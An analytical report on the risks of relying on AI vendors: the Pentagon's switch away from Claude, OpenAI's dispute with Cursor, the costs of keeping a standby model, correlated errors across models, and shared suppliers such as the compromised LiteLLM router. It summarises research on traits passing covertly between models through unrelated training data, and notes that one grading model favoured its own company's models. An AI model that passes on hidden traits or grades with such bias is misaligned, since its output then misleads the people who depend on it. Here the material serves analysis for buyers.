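The US defence department provides the best example of what it takes to remove a model already in use. Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. On 3 March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk and gave the department and its contractors six months to stop using its products.

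Claude was the first AI model approved for the military's classified networks, and staff had come to rely on it. *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (Military Times, 2026) cites staff who said that some work, such as searching large data sets, had gone back to Microsoft Excel. One contractor complained that Grok, xAI's model, often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Some users delayed switching, hoping the dispute would end. Joe Saunders, who runs a security company that works for the government, said that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months.

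Other companies had also built the model into their products. Palantir's Maven, a platform for analysing intelligence and selecting targets, used prompts and workflows that developers had created with Anthropic's coding tool. According to a source in CNA's *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software*, Palantir would have to change the model and rebuild parts of the software.

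The replacement took less time than Saunders expected but longer than Hegseth allowed. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported on 11 September that a fast-tracked migration of classified work was nearly complete. By mid-October, Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the Pentagon had already replaced Claude with no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Palantir sells the software in question, so Sankar had good reason to play down any trouble. Even by his account, the replacement took about seven months, although the Pentagon is one of the world's best-funded customers and its leadership had directly ordered the change.

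A tested alternative on the classified networks would have shortened this. One senior official who regretted the loss of Anthropic's coding tool also said that developers shouldn't depend on a single tool.

The legality of the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk is still unsettled. In August a federal court in California ruled that one version of the designation was invalid and unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public statements. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld another version under a different law (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

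Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the Washington court's reasoning rested on the leverage that access gives a vendor. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter its government model after deployment, but the court still thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could, in theory, send updates. Almost any vendor trains its own model and could do the same, so a contractor that replaces Claude with another company's model avoids the legal risk but still faces the danger the court described.

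The Pentagon could insist on its terms with Anthropic because other companies were willing to supply it. When customers can easily switch, a vendor has less power both to threaten them and to hold to a limit on how they use its model. People who think Anthropic was right to refuse may regard this as a disadvantage of having several vendors.

### OpenAI and Cursor

In the third case, the vendor gave notice. Cursor is a programming tool that became popular partly because developers could choose among models from several companies. SpaceX, which also owns xAI, completed its purchase of Cursor in August 2026. On 28 August, OpenAI said in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models on 12 November and would supply no new models in the meantime. It said Elon Musk's companies had broken its terms before. OpenAI's contract with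 Cursor gave it a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership.

Cursor had 76 days before it lost OpenAI's models, and it had plenty of alternatives. Its co-founder Michael Truell said OpenAI's models handled about 5 per cent of user traffic, according to The Indian Express's *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (2026). He said this during a dispute and may have chosen the figure that made OpenAI look least important. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026) quotes an Anthropic co-founder promising more computing power for Claude in Cursor.

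Developers who preferred OpenAI's models would have had a less complete substitute. They could have connected their own OpenAI accounts to Cursor and paid for usage separately, but Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) notes that this would not have worked for autocomplete, background agents or automations. They could also have installed OpenAI's coding extension.

OpenAI extended access beyond the November deadline instead of cutting it off, and on 2 December the two companies announced a new agreement. *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the tool, by then renamed Grok Build, will offer OpenAI's GPT-6 models, including the more capable ones. In return, OpenAI obtained stronger protections over how others use its models and their output.

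This fits Clayton and colleagues' account of a threat that changes the terms without being carried out. Having other suppliers presumably strengthened Cursor's position, although neither company has disclosed the financial terms and OpenAI had its own commercial reasons to keep the customer. An organisation that reached several models only through Cursor was in a weaker position than Cursor, because a dispute between two other companies could have cut off its access to one of them. Shared clouds and routing software create the same problem.

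### What a standby model costs

The three cases include dates and complaints but no total cost, and there are few published measurements of what it costs to switch AI models. It is easier to identify what the money is spent on.

To integrate a second model, an organisation has to make its software send requests in the form that model accepts and handle its answers. Even models from one vendor differ. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) lists settings that worked with OpenAI's older models but produce errors with their replacements, and one replacement can use tools only through a different interface. For simple programs, changing the model's name in the code may be enough.

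Testing a second model usually costs more than connecting to it. Instructions that work well with one model may produce worse answers from another, so the organisation has to run its own examples through both and have people judge the results. It has to repeat the tests whenever either vendor changes its model, because the earlier results may no longer hold.

Staff also have to learn how the second model behaves, including where it tends to go wrong. A contractor told Military Times that career IT staff hated the Pentagon's order and had only just made operators comfortable with AI. An organisation that splits its purchases between two vendors may also lose a volume discount.

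Finally, the second choice is often weaker. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, trail the best closed models by about four months. An organisation that was satisfied with the best closed model four months ago would therefore lose little by falling back on an open one now. For work that only the newest models can do, such as finding difficult software flaws, there may be no open model to fall back on. The estimate describes general ability, so the lag on a particular task could be longer or shorter.

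Downloaded weights protect a customer from the vendor, but a government can still forbid their use. UA.News' *Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models* describes a report in which two committees of the US House of Representatives found no American open model that matched the price and performance the market wants. The committees proposed banning Chinese models from federal systems and from work on federal contracts. Cursor, which had built one of its own models on a Chinese one, told the committees it would consider phasing out Chinese models. Under such a ban, a federal contractor might be unable to use a Chinese model it had chosen as its standby.

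Customers who stay with one vendor also have to pay to switch models. OpenAI planned to shut down GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, about sixteen months after releasing it, with six months' notice and no automatic transfer to a newer model. Versions that customers had adapted with their own data were due to stop working the same day. The recommended replacement for the cheaper GPT-5 mini is more expensive, at four times the old price for the text a customer sends and 2.5 times the old price for the text that comes back, although TecAdmin suggests that a cheaper model may do for simple work. An organisation that has good tests for these forced changes can also use them to check a second vendor's model, so part of the cost of a standby is money it would spend anyway.

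### One insurer's choice

In a hypothetical example with invented figures, a British insurer uses one American model to read claims and draft decisions. If the model became unavailable, the insurer would lose £40,000 each working day in overtime and late payments. Urgent claims, such as those from people whose homes have flooded, are a quarter of the work but would account for £30,000 of that loss.

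The insurer would need two working days to switch to a standby model, compared with 60 to connect, test and approve another model if it had no standby. The standby is somewhat weaker, so staff would have to check its output more carefully, which would cost £2,000 a day if the standby handled every claim.

The insurer also sends the standby a tenth of the work it is meant to cover, to make sure that it still functions. At list prices it buys £1 million of AI services a year, and its main vendor gives a 15 per cent discount to customers who buy at least £950,000 and 10 per cent to those who buy less. The second vendor gives no discount. The insurer compares a standby for all its claims with one for urgent claims only:

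| Yearly cost | All claims | Urgent claims only |
|---|---|---|
| Integration, spread over three years | £50,000 | £30,000 |
| Testing | £60,000 | £20,000 |
| Staff training | £30,000 | £20,000 |
| Lost discount | £60,000 | £3,750 |
| Extra checking in normal times | £50,000 | £12,500 |
| Total | £250,000 | £86,250 |

Without a standby, a cut-off would cost the insurer £40,000 a day for the 60 days before it had a replacement, or £2.4 million. With a standby for all claims, it would lose £80,000 in the first two days and spend £116,000 on extra checking over the other 58, saving about £2.2 million. The standby is worth paying £250,000 a year for if the yearly risk of a cut-off is above about 11 per cent, or one every nine years.

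Covering only the urgent claims would cost £86,250 a year and save about £1.7 million in a cut-off. That is worth paying if the annual risk of a cut-off is above 5 per cent, or one every twenty years. Extending the standby to routine claims would cost another £163,750 a year and save only £493,000 more in a cut-off, which is worthwhile only if the annual risk is above 33 per cent. The insurer should protect its urgent claims first, for much the same reason that Clayton and colleagues advise countries to diversify only a few inputs.

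If Washington stopped foreigners from using any American model, a second American vendor would not help, but an open-weight model on British servers might. Suppose the servers cost £60,000 a year more than the second vendor, and the model is so much weaker that checking costs three times as much. For urgent claims, the standby would cost £171,250 a year and save about £1.65 million in a cut-off, so the annual chance of a cut-off needed to justify it rises from 5 to about 10 per cent. Most of the extra cost comes from the servers. Using a weaker model hardly reduces the saving, because nearly all of the loss comes from having no model at all.

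Whichever of the two standbys it chose for urgent claims, the insurer would still have the main vendor's model read and help decide more than 97 per cent of its claims in an ordinary week.

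## Whether models from different vendors fail independently

The insurer in the last example kept its second model as a standby. It could instead run every claim through both models and have a member of staff look at any claim on which their answers differed. This would catch one model's error only if the other didn't make the same one. The check works best when the models' errors are independent, meaning that the second model is no more likely to get a claim wrong if the first did.

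### How correlation weakens a check

Error correlation, r, measures how far two models err on the same cases in the same direction. It is 0 if their errors have no linear relation and 1 if the relation is perfect. If each model errs on a share p of cases, the share on which both err is

both err = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

Suppose each model errs on 10 per cent of cases. If r is 0, the second term is zero and the models err together on 1 per cent of cases. If r is 0.5, they err together on 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, or 5.5 per cent. If r is 0.8, they err together on 8.2 per cent.

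On a yes-or-no question, such as whether a policy covers a claim, two models that are both wrong must give the same answer, so nobody is alerted:

| Error correlation | Both models err | First model's errors that the second exposes | Chance that an agreed answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% | 1.2% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% | 6.0% |
| 0.8 | 8.2% | 18% | 8.5% |

At a correlation of 0.8, the insurer pays for two models, but the answers they agree on are wrong 8.5 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for one model alone.

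When a question has many possible answers, comparing two models' answers can reveal an error even if both are wrong, because their wrong answers may differ. A buyer therefore needs to know how often both models are wrong, and how often they then give the same wrong answer.

### Programs written by separate teams

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), the idea of N-version programming dates from 1978. Several teams write a program from the same specification, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. If three versions each fail on one input in 1,000, and their failures are independent, two or more fail together on only about three inputs in a million.

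In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions from the same specification. Each version went through a million automated tests, according to the engineering writer Jack Ganssle. Knight and Leveson compared the joint failures with the predictions of a model that assumed independence, and rejected independence at the 99 per cent confidence level. They limited this conclusion to the particular problem the programmers had solved.

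The later *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) stresses that the individual versions were extremely reliable, yet they failed together substantially more often than expected. It also concludes that minor differences in how the programmers worked would do little to reduce these shared failures. A customer who buys from two AI vendors is relying on larger differences, but cannot assume they are large enough.

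Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment. Knight and Leveson complained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that critics had made inaccurate statements about their work. The result means that nobody can calculate the benefit of extra versions by multiplying their failure rates together. Extra versions can still be useful, because a vote among programs can catch errors when their failures aren't perfectly correlated.

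Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that measuring the benefit directly can be impossible for the most reliable software. If two programs each fail on one input in 10,000, independence implies a joint failure on one in 100 million. An engineer would have to run about 300 million tests without a joint failure to be 95 per cent confident that the rate was no higher. Language models are easier to test because they err far more often. If two models each err on 10 per cent of cases, 1,000 test cases should produce about 10 joint errors if the correlation between their errors, r, is 0 and 55 if it is 0.5.

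Language models have also made N-version programming cheap. The Shape of Code reports that the cost of paying several teams to write the same program used to be a major obstacle, and that people have now started experimenting with many generated versions. Whether these versions fail independently depends on the models that write them.

### How often models give the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often each pair of models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. The answers came from two public leaderboards, which rank models by their test scores. Stanford's Helm leaderboard supplied 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions, and one run by the company Hugging Face supplied 349 models' answers to 12,032.

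On Helm, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average. Each question had three wrong answers, so models picking among them at random would have agreed a third of the time. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the average was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for random picking. Nearly every pair of models agreed more often than chance.

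These percentages describe only the questions that both models got wrong, so they aren't error correlations. To combine the two measures, suppose two models each err on 10 per cent of questions, with an error correlation of 0.5. Both are wrong on 5.5 per cent of questions. If they give the same wrong answer on 60 per cent of those, comparing their answers fails to reveal the error on 3.3 per cent of all questions. If their errors were independent and each wrong answer were picked at random from three, that figure would be only 0.33 per cent.

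Kim and colleagues then estimated what makes two models more likely to agree on wrong answers. On Helm, sharing a developer raised agreement by only about 2 percentage points. Accuracy mattered much more. Their estimates imply agreement of about 74 per cent for two models from different companies that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average. The results from the Hugging Face leaderboard gave more support for changing vendor. A shared developer added about 7 points and a shared base architecture nearly 8, while the same increase in both models' accuracy added 5.

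A buyer who wants two good models therefore tends to choose from the group whose mistakes are most alike. Models from different vendors can also make almost identical mistakes. On about 22 per cent of the Helm questions, a model from Google and one from the company Writer were both wrong, and they gave the same wrong answer to 99.9 per cent of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models. A customer who had bought from both vendors would have gained almost no protection from comparing the models' answers.

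In the same study, one model marked another's answers without an answer key. The marker scored models less accurate than itself too highly, because it accepted any wrong answer that it would also have given. The inflation was often greater for models from the marker's own company.

### When everybody picks the best algorithm

As more customers choose the most accurate model, more of them share its mistakes. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan describe this problem in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021). As Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold summarise the result in *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), a shared scoring rule may look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than less precise evaluators who judge independently would.

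An invented example shows how this can happen. Two firms, choosing in random order, each hire one of three applicants, only one of whom is good. Each firm has a recruiter who ranks the good applicant first 50 per cent of the time. Both firms can replace their recruiters with the same algorithm, which ranks her first 58 per cent of the time. A recruiter or algorithm that doesn't rank her first is equally likely to rank her second or third.

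| | The other firm uses its recruiter | The other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| This firm's chance of hiring her with its recruiter | 40.6% | 38.1% |
| This firm's chance of hiring her with the algorithm | 46.1% | 39.5% |

The algorithm is the better choice whatever the other firm does, so both adopt it. Each then has a 39.5 per cent chance of hiring the good applicant, down from 40.6 per cent when both used recruiters. If the algorithm ranks her last, both firms reject her, whereas the second firm's recruiter would assess her afresh if the first firm's had overlooked her.

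The loss depends on the algorithm being only slightly better than the recruiters. If it ranked her first 70 per cent of the time, both firms would gain by sharing it.

Kim and colleagues had 20 models from five companies rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, then simulated firms that interviewed the top quarter of applicants. When 20 firms all used one model, 75 per cent of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 20 per cent when the firms used different models. If the firms' choices had been independent, the figure would have been 0.3 per cent. Using different models therefore prevented most of the exclusion, though some of the applicants whom every firm rejected were probably poor candidates.

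In a second simulation, each firm could hire only one person. Firms did best at hiring the applicants whom human raters preferred when they used the newest model from each AI company. Those models' errors were more correlated than those of randomly chosen models, but their better accuracy outweighed the loss of diversity. When all the firms shared a model, applicants who were hired were more likely to get a job they wanted, because the same people received several offers. A shared model may thus help some people while repeatedly excluding others, and an average can hide that exclusion.

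### Three forecasters that count as little more than one

Multiple-choice tests show whether models choose the same wrong answer, and forecasts also show whether they are too confident in the same direction. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) put 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all with known outcomes, to OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Spiro defined a model's error as the probability it gave minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. A model that gave a 70 per cent chance to something that didn't happen had an error of +0.7.

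The error correlation was 0.82 between GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 between GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 between Claude and Gemini. Some questions were old enough that their outcomes could have been in the models' training data. When Spiro removed 154 questions that all three models had answered correctly with high confidence, the average correlation rose from 0.77 to 0.78.

Averaging forecasts helps because errors in opposite directions cancel. If N forecasters have errors of equal variance and an average correlation of r, averaging them reduces the variance by as much as this number of independent forecasters would:

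effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1) × r)

With three models and r at 0.78, the effective number is 3 / 2.56, or about 1.2, slightly below Spiro's figure of about 1.3. Adding models hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, which is 1.28 here. Spiro cites research putting the correlation between human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. At 0.2, three people are worth 2.1 independent ones.

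However, part of the correlation between the models' errors isn't due to a shared fault. Two forecasters who both give a fair coin a 50 per cent chance of landing heads have identical errors on every toss, because neither could have known the result. Some of Spiro's questions will have been similarly unpredictable, which raises the correlation between any two sensible forecasters. The effective number is still a fair guide to what averaging gains, but the correlation of 0.78 overstates how far the models share a bias. All three did share a bias towards yes, overestimating how often it would be the answer by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

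The Metaculus community did much better than any of the models, with an average squared error of 0.084 compared with 0.161 for Claude, the best of the three. More accurate models have since replaced these three. If the pattern in Kim and colleagues' data continued, the newer models would be more alike.

### Which differences predict separate failures

A buyer could look for models whose answers seem different, but it matters how that difference is measured. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared two measures on 38 models (703 pairs). They gave each model 100 open-ended prompts, 50 times each, and collected about 190,000 responses. They tested which measure predicted shared wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks (standard sets of test questions).

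The first measure was distance in meaning, which a separate program calculated from what the responses were about. The second came from file compression. A compression program shortens text by exploiting patterns, so two texts with common patterns take up less space when it compresses them together. If C(x) is the compressed length of text x, and C(xy) that of both texts joined, then

distance = (C(xy) − the smaller of C(x) and C(y)) / the larger of C(x) and C(y)

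Suppose two responses compress to 500 and 600 bytes separately. If they compress to 800 bytes together, the distance is (800 − 500)/600, or 0.5. If they have little in common and compress to 1,050 bytes together, the distance is (1,050 − 500)/600, or about 0.92.

This raw distance also depends on which characters a model uses most, whatever their order. To correct for this, Tieman and Markou randomly shuffled the characters in each response to destroy its patterns, measured the distances again, and removed the part of the raw distance that the shuffled versions could explain. Pairs with a larger raw distance failed together slightly more often, but after the correction, pairs with a larger distance failed together less often.

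They measured the link by rank correlation, which compares the order of the pairs on the two scales. After allowing for the models' accuracy and for distance in meaning, the correlation was −0.216 (95 per cent interval −0.309 to −0.122), and it was negative on all ten benchmarks. Distance in meaning had no clear link with shared failure after allowing only for accuracy (−0.019), so two models can write about quite different things and still get the same questions wrong.

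The effect is useful but modest. Tieman and Markou scored shared failure on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is the maximum. The score fell from 0.167 among the most similar pairs to 0.086 among the least similar, so even the least similar pairs failed together more than chance would predict. A correlation of about −0.2 also leaves most of the difference between pairs unexplained. Nobody has yet shown that choosing models by this measure produces a better check, but a buyer could use it to draw up a shortlist because it requires no answer key or access to a model's internal workings.

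### Why separate companies' models make the same mistakes

The most obvious cause is shared training data. All the large vendors train on much of the public internet, so a popular misconception reaches every model. Spiro found some evidence for this by comparing the models' biases on five topics with those of human forecasters before ChatGPT appeared. The correlation was 0.87, and both groups were most overconfident about technology. The forecasters can't have learned these biases from chatbots that hardly anybody had used, so the models probably learned them from what people had written. With only five topics, the match could also be a coincidence.

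Vendors also use similar training methods. Most start from the transformer, the standard design for language models, and then adjust the model using people's ratings of its answers. If raters at different companies reward the same confident tone, the models may become overconfident in the same way. Spiro's study could not separate this cause from shared training data.

Models can also learn from each other. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on an older one's output, and the new model learns the mistakes in that output along with the correct answers. The same happens less deliberately when developers gather training text from the web, which already contains a lot of machine-written text.

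Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) that some traits can pass between models through data that seems unrelated to those traits. They gave a model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. After removing anything that broke the required format, they trained a second model on the sequences. The second model became much more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal.

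The preference passed from one model to the other mainly when both came from the same base model. Cloud and colleagues also proved a limited version of this result. If two models start from the same weights, a small training step on the first model's output moves the second model towards the first, whatever the output is about. The numbers seem to carry a pattern that affects only closely related models.

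This gives buyers a good reason to prefer models that different developers built from separate bases. Separate bases block most of this hidden transfer, but they don't stop a model from learning a mistake that is plainly written in its training data. Two vendors that build on the same open-weight model offer less protection. The experiments tested how traits spread, not how many of the shared errors on leaderboards arise this way.

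### How much agreement counts as too much

Two models may agree on wrong answers simply because some questions are hard. Suppose 80 per cent of questions are easy and every model gets 2.5 per cent of them wrong, while 20 per cent are hard and every model gets 40 per cent of those wrong. Each model then errs on 10 per cent of questions. Even if their errors are independent within each group, both models err on 3.25 per cent of questions, rather than the 1 per cent expected if their errors were independent overall, and their error correlation is 0.25.

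Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argue that earlier studies overlooked this. Nikhil Garg had also worked on the study by Kim and colleagues, so part of the criticism comes from one of its own authors. Jo and colleagues reanalysed data from the same two leaderboards with item response theory, a method that examiners use to separate the ability of candidates from the difficulty of questions. It estimates

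probability of a correct answer = Φ(a × θ + d)

Here θ is the model's ability, d is higher for easier questions, and a measures how sharply a question separates strong models from weak ones. Φ converts the total into a probability. Any agreement beyond the level expected from these values counts as excess.

Allowing for question difficulty removed most of the excess agreement between models on Helm, and some pairs then agreed slightly less than expected. The models on Helm might therefore fail almost independently, apart from tending to do worse on the same questions.

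A second experiment showed why that conclusion may be wrong. Jo and colleagues first analysed only OpenAI's models, which probably have similar designs and training data, and found almost no excess agreement. As they added other companies' models, the OpenAI models began to look correlated. The method estimates each question's difficulty from the models' answers, so if every model in the sample shares a weakness, the affected questions are classed as hard and the shared errors don't count as excess agreement. This may also have happened on Helm as a whole, and Jo and colleagues say they cannot tell which explanation is correct.

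The results were clearer on the Hugging Face leaderboard, which has a wider range of models. Its models fell into two clusters that matched their developers and model families better than their strengths in particular subjects. Jo and colleagues concluded that difficulty could not explain all the agreement there and that some monoculture exists. They also proved that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement, so an analyst has to justify the baseline in advance and report results for several baselines.

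The dispute is about the cause of joint errors, but they harm a buyer whatever the cause. In the example above, comparing yes-or-no answers misses 3.25 per cent of cases whether the models share training data or the same claims are just difficult for them. The cause matters when the buyer tries to improve the check. If the models make the same errors because of how developers trained them, a differently trained model may help. If the claims are hard for every model of similar ability, the buyer needs better information or an experienced person to review the claims.

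### What training for diversity can achieve

A developer could also try to train models that fail separately. Cohen and colleagues study this mathematically for algorithms that sort cases into two classes, such as loan applicants who will and won't repay. They ask whether several models trained on the same data can be much less likely to all be wrong about the same person.

They prove that this is sometimes impossible without more data. Suppose a group of good borrowers makes up one in 1,000 people, and a lender trains its models on 1,000 records. The chance that none of the group appears in the records is 0.999^1000, or 37 per cent. If none does, the data contain nothing that would let a model recognise such borrowers, so training ten models instead of one may not prevent their rejection. The lender would need about 4,600 records to reduce the chance of missing the whole group to 1 per cent.

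Models are much less likely to fail together if they are trained on separate data. If each model learns from its own independent sample and has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong about a given person, three models have a 0.0125 per cent chance of all being wrong. This requires three times as much data.

In other cases the error comes from random choices during training, so retraining on the same data with different random choices can help. Cohen and colleagues prove that it does if the training method is replicable, meaning that with the same random choices it usually gives the same answer on different samples of data. Let q be one model's chance of being wrong about a person, and ρ the chance that two samples lead to different answers. If q is below a half, then with probability at least 1 − √ρ, the chance that k models are all wrong is at most (2q + √ρ)^k.

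If q is 5 per cent and √ρ is 1 per cent, the limit for three models is 0.11³, or 0.13 per cent. But the data a replicable method needs grows at least roughly in proportion to 1/ρ², which is 100 million here. Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend splitting the data unless the developer needs replicability for another reason.

None of these proofs covers large language models that start from the same pretrained components, which are left for future work. The result about missing data probably still roughly applies to them. If the public web has no information about an unusual type of insurance claim, vendors who all train on the web may all get such claims wrong. The insurer's own records may then add more protection than a third vendor.

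### Measuring diversity before buying

A buyer can choose a second model without settling these debates. It can take cases with known answers from its own work, run each candidate on them, and count how often the candidate gives the same wrong answer as the main model. Suppose the insurer tests its main model, A, and two candidate checkers on 1,000 old claims, each with several possible outcomes. Model A gets 100 wrong.

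| | Checker B | Checker C |
|---|---|---|
| Claims the checker gets wrong | 120 | 150 |
| Claims that both it and A get wrong | 60 | 30 |
| Of these, same wrong answer | 45 | 15 |
| Error correlation with A | 0.49 | 0.14 |
| Disagreements for staff to review | 115 | 205 |

Checker B is more accurate, so an insurer that needs a standby should choose it. Checker C is better for exposing A's errors by comparing answers, because it would leave only 15 of them unnoticed, while B would leave 45. But with C, staff would have to review 90 more claims to catch those 30 extra errors. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the cost of an undetected error, which the insurer can estimate, but not from the number of vendors.

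The choice of test cases matters as much as their number. Easy claims produce few errors and so give little information, so the insurer should include difficult and unusual ones and report them separately. It should also use recent cases from its own files, which are unlikely to be in the vendors' training data. With only 15 shared wrong answers in the sample, the true rate could easily be half the measured rate or one and a half times it, so small differences between candidates mean little. The insurer has to repeat the test whenever an update changes one of the models.

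Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness*, an explainer for organisations that use several AI agents, recommends checking the models' training lineage and adding other methods, such as human review and rule-based checks. A rule that rejects any payment above the policy limit doesn't share a language model's blind spots. It also advises treating unanimous agreement on an ambiguous or novel case as a possible warning sign, because agreement looks the same whether the models are all correct or all making the same mistake.

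The insurer's staff should also check a random sample of the claims on which the models agree. If they review only disagreements, they will miss the errors that the models share.

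## Whether separate systems still depend on the same suppliers

Two models that never make the same mistake can still stop working at the same time if one company hosts both. An AI service depends on several layers of suppliers: the software that passes requests to the model, the cloud company that runs it, the designer of the chips, and the factory that makes them. Each supplier also has to obey a government. A customer who buys from several vendors has diversified only one of these layers, and any supplier the vendors share at another layer becomes the hub.

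A shared supplier limits what extra vendors can add. Suppose each vendor's service is down for a share a of the time, independently of the others, and every vendor also needs one supplier that is down for a share c. With n vendors, the share of time in which the customer has no model at all is

no model = 1 − (1 − c) × (1 − aⁿ)

If a is 1 per cent and c is 0.2 per cent, the formula gives these results:

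| Vendors | Hours a year with no model, nothing shared | Hours a year with no model, one shared supplier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88 | 105 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 18.4 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 17.5 |

With a shared supplier, the third vendor saves less than an hour a year.

### Routing software

LiteLLM is a free code library that developers build into their programs. It gives many vendors' models a common interface, so a program can switch between them with little rewriting. Some organisations also run it as a gateway that handles all their requests to AI models. The security firm Socket puts LiteLLM's downloads at about 23 million a week, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). Automated systems download the same package repeatedly, so this figure isn't a count of users.

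On 24 March 2026, a criminal group known as TeamPCP published two versions of LiteLLM that contained malware for stealing passwords and keys. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that they were available for about 40 minutes, while PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours 32 minutes and more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figures are probably better, because it runs the public index from which Python programmers download packages. An independent count of 46,996 downloads covered only 46 minutes.

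Many of those affected may never have chosen to use LiteLLM. The same independent analysis, which Willison (2026) links to in *LiteLLM Hack*, found 2,337 other packages that depended on it. Of these, 88 per cent allowed the malicious versions to be installed. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official packaged gateway were not affected, because it used fixed versions of its components.

The security company CloudSEK later identified more than 2,500 organisations and about 434,000 automated build systems that might have been exposed. In *FBI FLASH-20260702-01 Explained* (2026), CloudSEK stresses that this is a reconstruction and does not show that the malware ran in all of them. Another firm, Hudson Rock, linked a stolen 153-gigabyte archive to 2,488 corporate domains, which is stronger evidence that the theft was widespread.

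One confirmed victim was Mercor, a company that hires specialists to help train AI models for customers including OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta reportedly stopped working with Mercor after the breach, according to Mint's *Zuckerberg's Meta reportedly pauses work with Mercor*. A fault in routing software had therefore reached a contractor that rival laboratories shared. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that the three laboratories also had another supplier in common, an outside company that had run tests connected with security incidents at all three.

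Routing software is an attractive target because it often holds the keys to a customer's accounts with every vendor. Researchers quoted in Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026) point out that an attacker can collect these keys without breaking into any of the AI companies. A hostile party that controls the router could also read every request and alter every answer. A customer with four vendors and one router may therefore be more exposed to leverage from this kind of access than a customer with one vendor and no router.

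The March compromise began with another supplier, a security scanner that LiteLLM used to check its code. LiteLLM responded by isolating the stages of its release process and replacing long-lived passwords, according to *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026). These measures didn't prevent a second malicious release on 21 October, which had about 49,000 downloads, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). Within hours, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they could reach.

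PyPI advises developers to lock the versions they use and to wait a few days before installing new ones. A three-day wait would have avoided both attacks, since the malicious releases were gone within three hours. However, developers need an exception for urgent security updates, and waiting doesn't protect against a fault that nobody notices.

Ordinary faults in a router can also cut off every vendor behind it. LiteLLM (2026) lists an incident from September in which a customer's gateway repeatedly ran out of memory. A vendor kept failing and the router kept retrying while a separate database was unreachable, so the record of retries grew until the system crashed. A standby model behind that gateway would have been unavailable when the customer needed it.

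A router's developer gains much less leverage by withdrawing it, because installed copies keep working and programs can connect to each vendor directly instead. But direct connections also depend on suppliers. In May 2026, attackers published a malicious version of Mistral's own Python package. LiteLLM doesn't use that package, so its users weren't affected.

### Cloud hosting

The research firm Synergy estimates that Amazon, Microsoft and Google took more than 60 per cent of world spending on cloud infrastructure in late 2025. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority found that Amazon and Microsoft each had between 30 and 40 per cent of the British market in 2024.

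Rival AI vendors rent computing power from the same companies. In November 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy $38 billion worth from Amazon, which was already Anthropic's main cloud supplier. Two weeks later, Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion worth from Microsoft, which had hosted OpenAI for years. These deals make each vendor less dependent on one cloud, but a fault at Amazon or Microsoft can now affect both.

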